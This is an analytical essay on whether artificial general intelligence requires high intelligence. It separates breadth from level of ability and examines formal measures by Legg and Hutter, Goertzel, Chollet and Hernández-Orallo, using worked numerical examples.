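Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give the most explicit recent argument that generality doesn't depend on intelligence. They want researchers who evaluate language models to measure generality and to stop trying to measure intelligence, which they regard as a vague concept with no agreed definition. "Intelligence is not what enables generality," they write. They find three assumptions behind the usual tests of intelligence:

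- **Generality:** developers should aim for a system that does well at a wide range of tasks.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks is enough to show how capable a system is.
- **Realism:** intelligence is a real underlying property that explains why a system succeeds.

Dhar and colleagues accept the assumption of generality and reject the other two. To show that generality doesn't depend on them, they imagine three engineers, each designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to maximize average performance across all three sports, and the robot learns things in one that help it in the others. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that success in every sport comes from a hidden "athletic intelligence". This is a list of numbers, which a separate rule for each sport turns into a level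 of performance. According to Dhar and colleagues, this engineer fails too, because the sports make incompatible demands and no finite list of numbers can capture them all.

They stipulate these outcomes rather than derive them. The third engineer's failure is especially doubtful. A list of three numbers, one for how well the robot plays each sport, would fit their definition, because the rule for each sport could pick out the right number. If the sports do make incompatible demands, the first engineer will have trouble too. If the first robot has learned something that helps in all three sports, a realist could reasonably say that this is what "athletic intelligence" means.

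Their definition of generality also has a problem, because it already includes level of performance. They score a system from 0 to 1 on each task and define its generality as its expected score over all tasks, which is an average weighted by how often each task comes up. As with the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, high scores on some tasks can make up for zeros on others. By this definition, a chess program would become more general simply by getting better at chess.

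Dhar and colleagues later criticize averages themselves. Two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so they conclude that a good evaluation must also consider how success declines as tasks get harder. This approach is better, but it makes difficulty part of the measurement of generality.

As evidence, Dhar and colleagues compare how models rank on existing tests. Many researchers treat the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of intelligence, while LMArena ranks language models by which of two answers people prefer. Dhar and colleagues find that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score does not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. ARC-AGI scores also do not reliably indicate how well a model will do at practical tasks such as answering questions, extracting information from text and programming.

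The disagreement between ARC-AGI and LMArena is a good reason not to choose a model by its ARC-AGI score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't justify conclusions about a system's abilities in general. But the disagreement can't show that generality is independent of intelligence, because neither test measures breadth directly. It isn't evidence about intelligence at all if ARC-AGI fails to measure intelligence. If ARC-AGI does measure it, the disagreement shows only that intelligence is a poor guide to which answers people like, which may depend on tone or layout.

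A mathematical argument in the same paper has a similar limitation. Dhar and colleagues show that testing a system on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating its average performance by a factor of about √n, so a test with 25 tasks has about a fifth of the error. This is a reason to evaluate systems on many tasks, but it doesn't explain how a system comes to do well on them.

The paper's main conclusion is therefore that an evaluator can measure how broad a system is without first deciding what intelligence is or whether it exists. Someone can likewise compare cars by timing them over a mile without knowing anything about engines, though the cars still need engines. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence may exist and argue only that mentioning it adds nothing useful to an evaluation.

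Denying that intelligence is a single thing doesn't show that a general system can manage with only a little of it. People who deny it can explain breadth by the overlapping demands of different tasks. A system could then do well at many tasks without having any single general capacity, much as Godfrey Thomson argued about human test scores. But most people would call a system intelligent if it had many small abilities that were useful almost everywhere.

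### What different domains have in common

The wiki page on *general intelligence* uses the same kind of overlap to argue that abilities in different domains tend to rise together. Humans are better than chimpanzees at building ships, working metal and fighting with swords, and evolution didn't prepare them for each of these separately. According to the page, such tasks must therefore share a lot of mental work. A ship's captain and a smith both have to control their movements in real time and correct their mistakes as they go, though an ancient Greek would have seen little resemblance between them. If human brains are better at this sort of control, humans will be better at both jobs and at many others. The page calls this example hugely oversimplified, since humans and chimpanzees differ in many other ways.

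How much two tasks have in common is a factual question, and the answer varies from pair to pair. At one extreme, an AI that can reliably drive any blue car must be able to cope with roads it has never seen, so it can also drive a red car unless its developers add something to prevent it. At the other extreme, a program can play perfect noughts and crosses without being able to do anything else. Some people predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, but a specialized program achieved it.

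The page also argues that people tend to underestimate the overlap between tasks such as sailing and metalwork. The differences between a ship and an anvil are obvious, but it took neuroscience to reveal what the two activities have in common. If further discoveries about the brain are likely to reveal more similarities, people should already assume that more exist than they can see.

If different tasks require largely the same mental work, a system can hardly be excellent in one domain and useless in a closely related one, so high ability will tend to bring breadth. It doesn't follow that breadth requires high ability. A learner who drives blue cars badly will drive red cars just as badly. Likewise, a system that did the shared mental work poorly might do a very wide range of tasks poorly, and so be broad at a low level of ability.

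The conclusion that a general system must be highly intelligent also requires the premise that the common work is of little use until a system can do it well. This is true of some tasks. Someone who can keep only two steps of an argument in mind at once will not even partly understand a proof that requires keeping track of five. If most tasks were like this, a mind below a certain level could do only a few of them, and one slightly above it could do many.

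### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis argues for a threshold of this kind in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), a LessWrong post. Ruthenis holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and compares this to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can if it has enough time and memory, but no amount of memory gives this ability to a machine that falls just short of Turing-completeness.

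Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe, and can group simpler things into new concepts, such as thinking of a crowd of traders as a market. They can also plan with a new concept straight away. Someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could hear the rules, think for an hour and then easily beat an opponent who moved at random. They would notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game, even an imagined one. Ruthenis believes that most animals learn about things only by interacting with them, and that any agent in a world too big for it to represent in full needs the human kind of thinking.

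Ruthenis treats generality as all or nothing but explicitly rejects the idea that every general system must be highly intelligent. The part of a mind that does the general reasoning might have very little computing power. The rest of the mind might seldom use it, or might override it with instincts and habits. Such a mind would perform poorly, but it would still be fully general in the sense that no kind of problem was closed to it. On this account, a weak AGI is possible because general systems can differ in how intelligent they are.

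Ruthenis doubts that anyone would get much use out of a weak AGI, because the weak stage would probably be short and hard to notice. Developers already train AI systems with enormous amounts of computation, so a system that acquired general reasoning would have far more than general reasoning requires, and might become superhuman almost at once. This prediction about how developers will build AGI implies that the first AGI will probably be highly intelligent, but not that AGI has to be.

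Commenters on the post dispute the all-or-nothing claim. One points out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low, since a computer with one type of instruction can meet it. If general intelligence is similar, simple neural networks may have crossed the threshold by 1995, and nearly all progress since then has been in level of intelligence. Ruthenis replies that if such a simple and widely useful method existed, people would have discovered it and would be using it everywhere. The commenter answers that a method can be universal without being efficient, since the simplest Turing-complete machine can run any program but doesn't make good programs easier to find.

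They also disagree about why humans are so different from other animals. The commenter thinks that many animals have much the same basic ability to learn and plan as humans, and that language and culture let humans accumulate knowledge over generations. Ruthenis answers that only a mind that already has general intelligence can develop language and culture. If the commenter is right, much of a modern person's breadth comes from other people's discoveries, and a mind of modest ability could become much broader by joining a culture. Experiments on animals provide some evidence, but they can't easily separate the effects of culture from those of the brain.

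Another commenter suggests that general intelligence is more like the sum of a geometric series. For example, if each idea a system has leads to r further ideas on average, one idea gives rise to 1 + r + r² + … ideas in total, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit once r reaches 1. A steady increase in r could therefore look like a sudden jump. The analogy is helpful because it allows for a threshold but still lets systems below it be general to some extent.

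The history of AI research also counts against the wiki page's suggestion that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. People once thought that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required some general core of intelligence, and in each case researchers found a way to do without it. But this is stronger evidence about skill breadth than about learning breadth. It shows that developers can give a system many separate abilities without first creating a general intelligence, but not that such a system could acquire new abilities for itself.

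One critic objects that the case rests on too many uncertain assumptions. If there were ten, each independent and 90% likely, the chance that all were true would be only about 35%. Ruthenis replies that the model is based on a lot of evidence about how people think, but had not yet collected the studies that would support it. The post explains the all-or-nothing view clearly but gives little reason to believe it.

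### Broad but shallow

In *AGI versus “broad, shallow intelligence”* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposes the term “broad, shallow intelligence” for systems that can attempt almost anything but do little of it dependably. He applies it to the language models of the time, which he says had very wide uses but invented facts, failed to check their own work and made elementary mistakes in reasoning. On river-crossing puzzles, they often relied on the wording of similar puzzles instead of reasoning about boats, rivers and people.

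Such a system would be general without being very intelligent if breadth of skill were enough, but Marcus denies that it is. He quotes Ben Goertzel, who says that AGI was supposed to mean both a human range of knowledge and abilities and a human-like ability "to generalize from experience to very different situations". Goertzel had seen no system centred on a language model that came close to this ability to generalize. In his view, OpenAI's o3 model didn't have a human range of abilities either, because it was far better than people at some things and much worse at others.

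Marcus asks for reliability, reasoning about the things that words refer to, and the ability to cope with situations unlike those in training. These all differ from the ability to do very hard tasks. A seven-year-old who really understands addition knows little mathematics, but may still add reliably and apply addition to new situations.

Marcus is troubled mostly by mistakes on easy problems. He quotes with approval François Chollet's test, by which AI has not reached AGI while it is still easy to think of problems that ordinary people can solve without training and AI can't. Shane Legg agreed, adding that the problems should be cognitive. A system could pass this test without being able to do anything an ordinary person can't. A model that can write a sophisticated essay but fails at a slightly altered children's puzzle is highly capable in some areas but has gaps in its breadth. Marcus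 and Goertzel therefore give good reasons to think that AGI requires more than having many skills, but not that it requires exceptional intelligence.

Mistakes are also weaker evidence against general intelligence than Marcus implies. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, surprising errors, even on easy tasks, don't by themselves show that a system lacks it. People also misread questions, fall for trick puzzles and remember things that never happened. It matters more whether a system fails in a whole class of new situations, and a list of individual blunders can't establish that.

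### Having skills and learning new ones

Much of this dispute comes from using "general" for two kinds of breadth, skill breadth and learning breadth. Dhar and colleagues define generality as performance across tasks, not as generalization in the learning-theory sense, so their argument is about skill breadth. If that is what "general" means, a general system needn't be very intelligent, since an assistant with enough simple built-in skills would qualify. This doesn't contradict the wiki page, Ruthenis or Goertzel, because they use "generality" to mean something closer to learning breadth.

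*If Anyone Builds It* recommends judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows, and compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on those routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited and plan a route around heavy traffic. Even a list of routes long enough to cover every journey Alice was likely to make wouldn't help her if she moved to another town.

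The same distinction applies to AI systems. In the thread that prompted the argument about mice, Kaj observes that language models are general because developers can train them to do a very wide range of tasks. They are much less general in what they can learn during use. The breadth of a training method also differs from the breadth of any system it produces. A variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo achieved record-breaking results in chess, but a copy trained only on Go couldn't play chess. The argument about mice confuses these two kinds of breadth by treating a design that could produce a general mind as if it were already one.

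In practice, it can be hard to tell skill breadth from learning breadth. Ruthenis gives the example of telling a language model that a nonsense word stands for −1 and asking it to add 3. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. It has learned something new, but it may have done so by putting the word into a pattern it already had for solving equations. Ruthenis suggests that the language models of 2023 did everything this way, by filling in patterns from a vast collection, some of them very abstract. With enough patterns, a system might be able to handle nearly any task people thought to give it.

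Ruthenis's evidence for this was that the models' ideas seemed stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs. That evidence is out of date, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Ruthenis anticipated the defence that a system might make a discovery by combining two known ideas that no human expert had brought together. But human discoveries often combine known ideas too, and most people would fail a test of general intelligence that required inventing an entire science.

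The remaining disagreement is about how little intelligence a system could have and still learn a wide range of new tasks. One answer is that it would need hardly any, because in every domain it could try things at random and keep whatever succeeded. Suppose that a task consists of ten choices between two options, and that the system finds out whether it has succeeded only at the end. At one attempt per second, it could try all 1,024 possible sequences in about 17 minutes, but trying all the possible sequences of fifty choices would take about 36 million years.

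A random learner is therefore general in principle but can learn only very easy tasks in practice. To learn harder ones, it needs either feedback along the way or a way to rule out most of the possibilities in advance. Ruling out possibilities in advance is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, which gives some support to the view that learning a broad range of tasks requires a certain level of intelligence. That level depends on the tasks, however. Cooking, bookkeeping and conversation all have easy versions that a weak learner might manage, so it could be quite broad without doing any of them well. It would be unable to learn only the kinds of task that have no version easy enough for it.

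## Do formal measures of intelligence already include breadth?

Whether a broad system can have little intelligence depends partly on what "intelligence" means, and several researchers have defined it precisely enough to check whether it includes breadth. Some of their measures add up performance across many environments, so breadth raises the score by definition. Others measure how efficiently a system learns, separately from the range of things it can learn.

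### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They summed up the common elements as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which makes breadth part of intelligence from the start. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the same two computer scientists turned this phrase into a formula:

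Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and its terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives signals and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.
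- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. If one environment's program is 20 bits longer than another's, it counts for about a millionth as much.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well in simple environments and so get a high score.

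Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Agent | Simple (0.5) | Medium (0.25) | Complex (0.125) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even agent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Simple-game specialist | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Complex-game specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Weak all-rounder | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0875 |

The even agent and the simple-game specialist have the same total, so the total alone doesn't always show whether an agent is broad. A high enough total does, because no agent can get more than 0.5 from a single environment. High intelligence therefore requires breadth by this measure. But an agent can be broad without being highly intelligent, since the weak all-rounder has some success in every environment and still has the lowest total.

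The full measure gives similar results. Deep Blue plays superb chess but can do nothing else, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an extremely simple learner that records which actions have led to rewards. This learner repeats the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can take advantage of some regularity in almost any environment.

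The formula covers planning too. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, so one that looks two steps ahead scores higher.

How the formula treats level is less clear, because its weights depend on an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. A very complex environment could give the full reward whatever the agent did. When complexity does make an environment hard, the environment's weight is so small that mastering it adds almost nothing to the agent's score. Nobody could therefore divide that score into one part for breadth and another for level.

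Nobody can calculate an exact score either, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward, and looked for a workable substitute.

### Goertzel's three measures

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, adapted universal intelligence to minds that are partly general and partly specialized, as human minds are. He calls the result pragmatic general intelligence. In simplified form, it is:

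Σ (weight of environment) × (weight of goal) × (success at that goal in that environment)

The weights can reflect the environments and goals that a real system is likely to have. For an office assistant, filing could count for far more than finding food in a forest. The formula then measures how well a system would do under those conditions, but it is still a weighted total, so it mixes breadth with level.

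Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, adjusts this total for the computation the system uses. If the even agent uses ten units of computation and the weak all-rounder uses one, dividing their totals by these amounts gives 0.035 and 0.0875, which makes the all-rounder 2.5 times as intelligent. Under this measure, a broad system that does everything badly could still count as highly intelligent if it used little enough computation.

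Legg and Hutter would reject that result. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency an important aim for AI research but not part of intelligence.

Goertzel also proposes a separate "degree of generality", to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. One formula that can do this is entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

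H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of an agent's total that comes from each environment. The even agent gets 4/7 of its total from the simple environment, 2/7 from the medium one and 1/7 from the complex one, so H is about 1.38. The simple-game specialist gets its whole total from one environment, so H is 0. The weak all-rounder has the same entropy as the even agent, because dividing every score by four leaves the shares unchanged. Entropy therefore measures breadth independently of level, so the two are separable in principle.

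However, an agent that acted at random would get a little reward in many environments, so its entropy might be very high. A usable measure of breadth would have to exclude success that chance alone could produce.

### Chollet and efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks. This efficiency depends on how much knowledge the system started with, how much practice it had, and how much the test situations differed from those it practised on. If two systems have the same starting knowledge and the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent.

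The formal version of the definition separates a learner from the programs it produces. During training, the learner writes a program for a task, gets feedback on the program's responses and revises it. The finished program then faces new situations without further help from the learner. The program's performance measures skill, whereas intelligence belongs to the learner. In the same way, a chess program shows the intelligence of its engineers. Chollet compares such programs to the ink and paper a mathematician uses to write down a proof.

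Developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. One way is to build in the solution, as Deep Blue's engineers did. Another is to give the system so much practice that almost every new situation resembles an old one. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations with a good response to each, and meets any new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at learning than before.

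OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs, because people aren't born knowing how to play games like chess and have far less time to practice.

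This definition has to separate scope from intelligence because efficiency can't be measured until someone specifies the tasks. Suppose one system can learn any office job but needs 10,000 hours of practice for each. Another can learn any board game in ten hours but can't learn anything else. The office system has more learning breadth, while the games system is far more efficient within its scope. The definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent overall.

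On this definition, learning breadth requires some intelligence, because a system that couldn't acquire skills would have no efficiency. But the office system shows that a little can be enough. That system's slowness might not matter commercially, since 10,000 hours is about 14 months of continuous running and a company could train many copies at once.

Chollet doesn't always separate the two ideas. Elsewhere in the paper he uses "intelligence" to mean extreme generalization, the ability to handle entirely new tasks across a wide range of domains. This definition again includes breadth, so the games system isn't intelligent under it, however fast it learns.

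### Wang and adaptation

In a definition collected by Legg and Hutter, the AI researcher Pei Wang describes intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A newborn child can be intelligent by this definition even though it can do hardly anything, because it adapts despite knowing very little. An animal that adapted very well to a single habitat could also be intelligent, because the definition does not require any range of tasks or level of difficulty.

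Like Xu's, the definition allows broad skills without intelligence, because a system with a built-in answer for every situation would never have to adapt.

Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence shouldn't mention limited resources. If every possible system has limits, they needn't be mentioned. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines using it were intelligent. But Legg and Hutter agree with Wang that adaptation is important. They point out that a system may solve a hard problem immediately just because it has experience, or eventually just by trial and error, so intelligence seems to lie in how quickly a system learns.

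### Who chooses the weights?

Any measure that adds up performance over many environments needs weights, and critics argue that no choice of weights is neutral. In universal intelligence, the weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the "reference machine", the idealized computer that runs them. Switching to another machine changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a fixed-length program can translate between the two machines. But even a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

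Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can matter. In one of their environments, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it gets the full reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. The theory permits weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Under such weights, an agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights can score almost nothing. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that never does anything, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some permitted weights. The two, one of whom co-invented the measure, conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

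*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting those environments by simplicity.

It is hard to dismiss the weights in these examples as unnatural ones that a sensible reference machine would avoid, because nobody has found a principled way to decide which machines are natural. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't help, as Leike and Hutter note, because someone still has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

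These results show that the formula isn't neutral, but not that all weights are equally good. A measure that gives 99.9% of the weight to one environment doesn't test performance across a wide range of environments. A broad agent's score also tends to depend less on the choice of weights. If the simple and complex environments in the earlier table swapped weights, the even agent's total would stay at 0.35, while the simple-game specialist's would fall to 0.0875.

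### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s limit how general any problem-solving method can be. They imply that all methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if every problem counts equally. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a string of three 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. If all strings are equally likely, a program that predicts 0 after 00 is right half the time, and so is one that predicts 1. A program can do better than chance only if some strings are more likely than others and its assumptions about which are correct.

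Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv use this result in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that nobody could build a system that meets a definition of AGI covering everything computable. They add that a system that had to divide finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

Legg and Hutter point out that the theorems don't apply to universal intelligence because it doesn't weight all environments equally. Unequal weights also weaken the argument about energy. If the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the first ten environments account for 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent could ignore all the others with almost no effect on its score. The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together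 can help when the tasks have a common structure.

Chollet argues that the tasks that matter in practice are not a fair sample of all possible tasks, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialized environment. A system whose assumptions suit this universe could therefore do well on a very broad range of real tasks. The theorems rule out only a system that does better than others at every conceivable task.

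### Against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend the objection about weights to any scale that reduces intelligence to a single number. They imagine listing all the types of cognitive task, weighting them by importance and combining a system's results, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses. One method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result. Vision, for example, takes extremely complex processing, but there is no obvious way to weigh it against solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out would ignore a large part of most people's mental abilities.

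In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) likewise denies that any number or list of numbers can capture intelligence in general. But he thinks researchers can measure particular aspects of it, including skill at achieving goals.

Some comparisons, however, don't depend on the weights. The even agent does better than the weak all-rounder in all three environments, so its total is higher whatever the weights are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. Their objection is most serious when two systems have different strengths, as AI systems and people do.

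The weights also matter less if abilities tend to rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. How strongly they are correlated is a factual question, and the answer may differ between people, animals and AI systems.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that it seems general only because people judge generality by what humans do. Evolution fitted human minds to tasks that mattered for survival, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier than walking for computers. They even deny that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is objectively good at chess, because ordinary computers can play far better. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, similarly argues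 that humans are not general intelligences, and that AGI is therefore different from human-level AI.

The chess example is about level of skill rather than breadth. Carlsen can play chess and most people can learn to, so chess is within the range of tasks humans can do, even if all humans are weak players compared with computers. Showing that people lack breadth would require tasks they can't do at all.

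Chollet gives better examples of problems that people handle poorly. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but effectively cannot in four. On some large problems they often do no better than random search, so those problems are outside their range by any reasonable minimum standard.

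Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that Goldfeder and colleagues' argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

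Both sides' standards for generality are too extreme to be useful here. With unlimited time and memory, even a random learner might count as general in Hassabis's sense, and no system is general if the word means able to do everything. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness suggests a more ordinary meaning. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, and it makes sense to call this general fitness even though that person could not survive on Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues call such limited generality a contradiction in terms, but their own alternative to AGI still depends on the range of tasks a system can learn, as well as how fast it learns them.

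### Independence without a neutral scale

If the critics of a single scale are right, nobody can say whether AGI requires high intelligence without first saying which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. Those who think AGI must be highly intelligent can't point to a single quantity it needs a lot of, and those who disagree can't call a system general but unintelligent without saying what it is bad at.

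Breadth and level remain separable in principle, because one can still assess each against a chosen list of tasks. Particular examples can also withstand the objection if they hold up on almost any reasonable list, as Deep Blue does by being narrow on all of them. A convincing example of a broad system with a low level would have to hold up equally well, and it would fail if grouping the tasks differently made the system look narrow.

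The statistical independence of breadth and level is harder to establish without a neutral scale, because any correlation between them depends on the tasks chosen as well as on the systems. If most tasks on a list need good working memory, systems with better memories will do more of the tasks and harder ones, so breadth and level will rise together. A list of tasks with little in common could give a much weaker correlation for the same systems. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several lists, even if they used a measure designed to separate generality from ability, such as the one the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo proposed.

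## Can breadth and level be measured separately?

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed one number for generality and another for capability, and calculated both for people, animals and AI systems. They also asked whether a general system could be "not very intelligent", such as an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing harder. Such a system is a less familiar idea than its opposite, the savant, who is brilliant at a few things.

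### Even scores can mislead

Measuring breadth by evenness, as entropy does, can give the wrong answer. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with an invented example. Two systems attempt six tasks with four questions each, and both answer 62.5% of the questions correctly. System A gets two or three questions right in every task. System B gets all four right in three tasks, three right in a fourth and none in the other two. A looks more general because its scores are more even.

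When the questions are sorted by difficulty instead, B's scores are uneven, because it is consistently right on easy questions and does much worse on hard ones. A does about equally well at every difficulty, even though it fails every question from one of the four subject areas. Whether a system's scores look even therefore depends on how the test designers grouped the questions. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out another problem with evenness: a system that fails at everything has perfectly even scores.

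Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead call a system fully general if it can handle all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is.

### From a curve to two numbers

The calculation starts with a graph of how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. If h is the difficulty and ψ(h) is the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves, there are four steps:

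1. **Capability** is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
2. **The first moment** is the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh.
3. **Spread** combines the two: S = √(2M − Ψ²).
4. **Generality** is 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and a simple all-rounder solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none beyond it. Its capability, the area under its curve, is 3. Its first moment is 3²/2 = 4.5, so its spread is √(2 × 4.5 − 3²) = 0 and its generality is unlimited. An uneven system that solves 60% of the tasks at every difficulty has a capability of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and a first moment of 0.6 × 50 = 30. Its spread is √(2 × 30 − 6²), or about 4.9, so its generality is about 0.2.

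The formula works because a system with a given capability has the smallest first moment when it succeeds only on the easiest tasks. Replacing an easy success with a hard one leaves the capability unchanged but increases the first moment, and therefore the spread.

Raw generality has no upper limit and depends on the units of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. It compares a system's squared spread with two others that are possible at the same capability: that of a system equally successful at every difficulty, and that of a system that solves only the hardest tasks. If q is the maximum difficulty, these are Ψ(q − Ψ) and 2Ψ(q − Ψ). Normalised generality is then:

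γ = −√((S² − Ψ(q − Ψ)) / (Ψ(q − Ψ)))

For any system that does better on easy tasks, the fraction is negative and has no real square root. The formula gives the intended range only if one takes the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restores the sign.

| System | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple all-rounder: everything up to 3 | 3 | 0 | Unlimited | +1 |
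| Strong all-rounder: everything up to 6 | 6 | 0 | Unlimited | +1 |
| Gradual decline: from 100% at 0 to none at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 | +0.82 |
| Uneven system: 60% at every difficulty | 6 | 4.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Hard-task specialist: only tasks from 7 to 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.15 | −1 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a system with a negative score "abstruse" because it does worse on easy tasks than on hard ones. Highly general systems are predictable. A fully general system that solves one task will also solve every easier task. If two systems are fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

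### What the generality score means

The simple and strong all-rounders have the same generality but different capabilities, so the two quantities can be separated in principle. In the conference slides *Diversity Unites In Intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) suggested that a very general system with low capability could count as AGI while being far from human. He called such a system "baby AGI" or "limited AGI".

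This separation depends on "general" meaning that a system has no gaps below its own limit. The measure rates the strong all-rounder and the simple one equally because neither has such gaps. By a plain count of tasks, the strong one is broader, since it can do everything the simple one can and more. A system that could solve every task up to difficulty 0.01 but nothing harder would also have unlimited generality, although it could do almost nothing. A high generality score is therefore impressive only when the system is capable enough to do a reasonable variety of things.

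A low score can also have two different causes. The uneven system might do three fifths of the subject areas perfectly and the rest not at all, or it might do every subject unreliably. Only the first is a lack of breadth. An earlier version of the measure, by Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, separates the two by counting a task as accomplished only if the system would succeed often enough, for example 70% of the time. At that threshold, a system with a 60% chance of success on every task would accomplish none of them, while one that did 60% of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest would accomplish 60%. The 2021 version uses average success, so it does not distinguish the two.

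### Why the two might rise together anyway

Even if capability and generality are separate quantities, limited resources could link them. Hernández-Orallo treats a task's difficulty as the effort needed to solve it. Suppose an animal species already solves every task up to difficulty 10. With 10.5 more units of effort, it could learn to solve every task between 10 and 11, which adds 1 to its capability. With the same effort, it could instead specialise and learn one in ten of the tasks between 10 and 17.6, which adds only 0.76. General improvement is the better use of effort if all difficulties are equally common and equally rewarding, but specialising is better when the environment keeps presenting the same few hard tasks.

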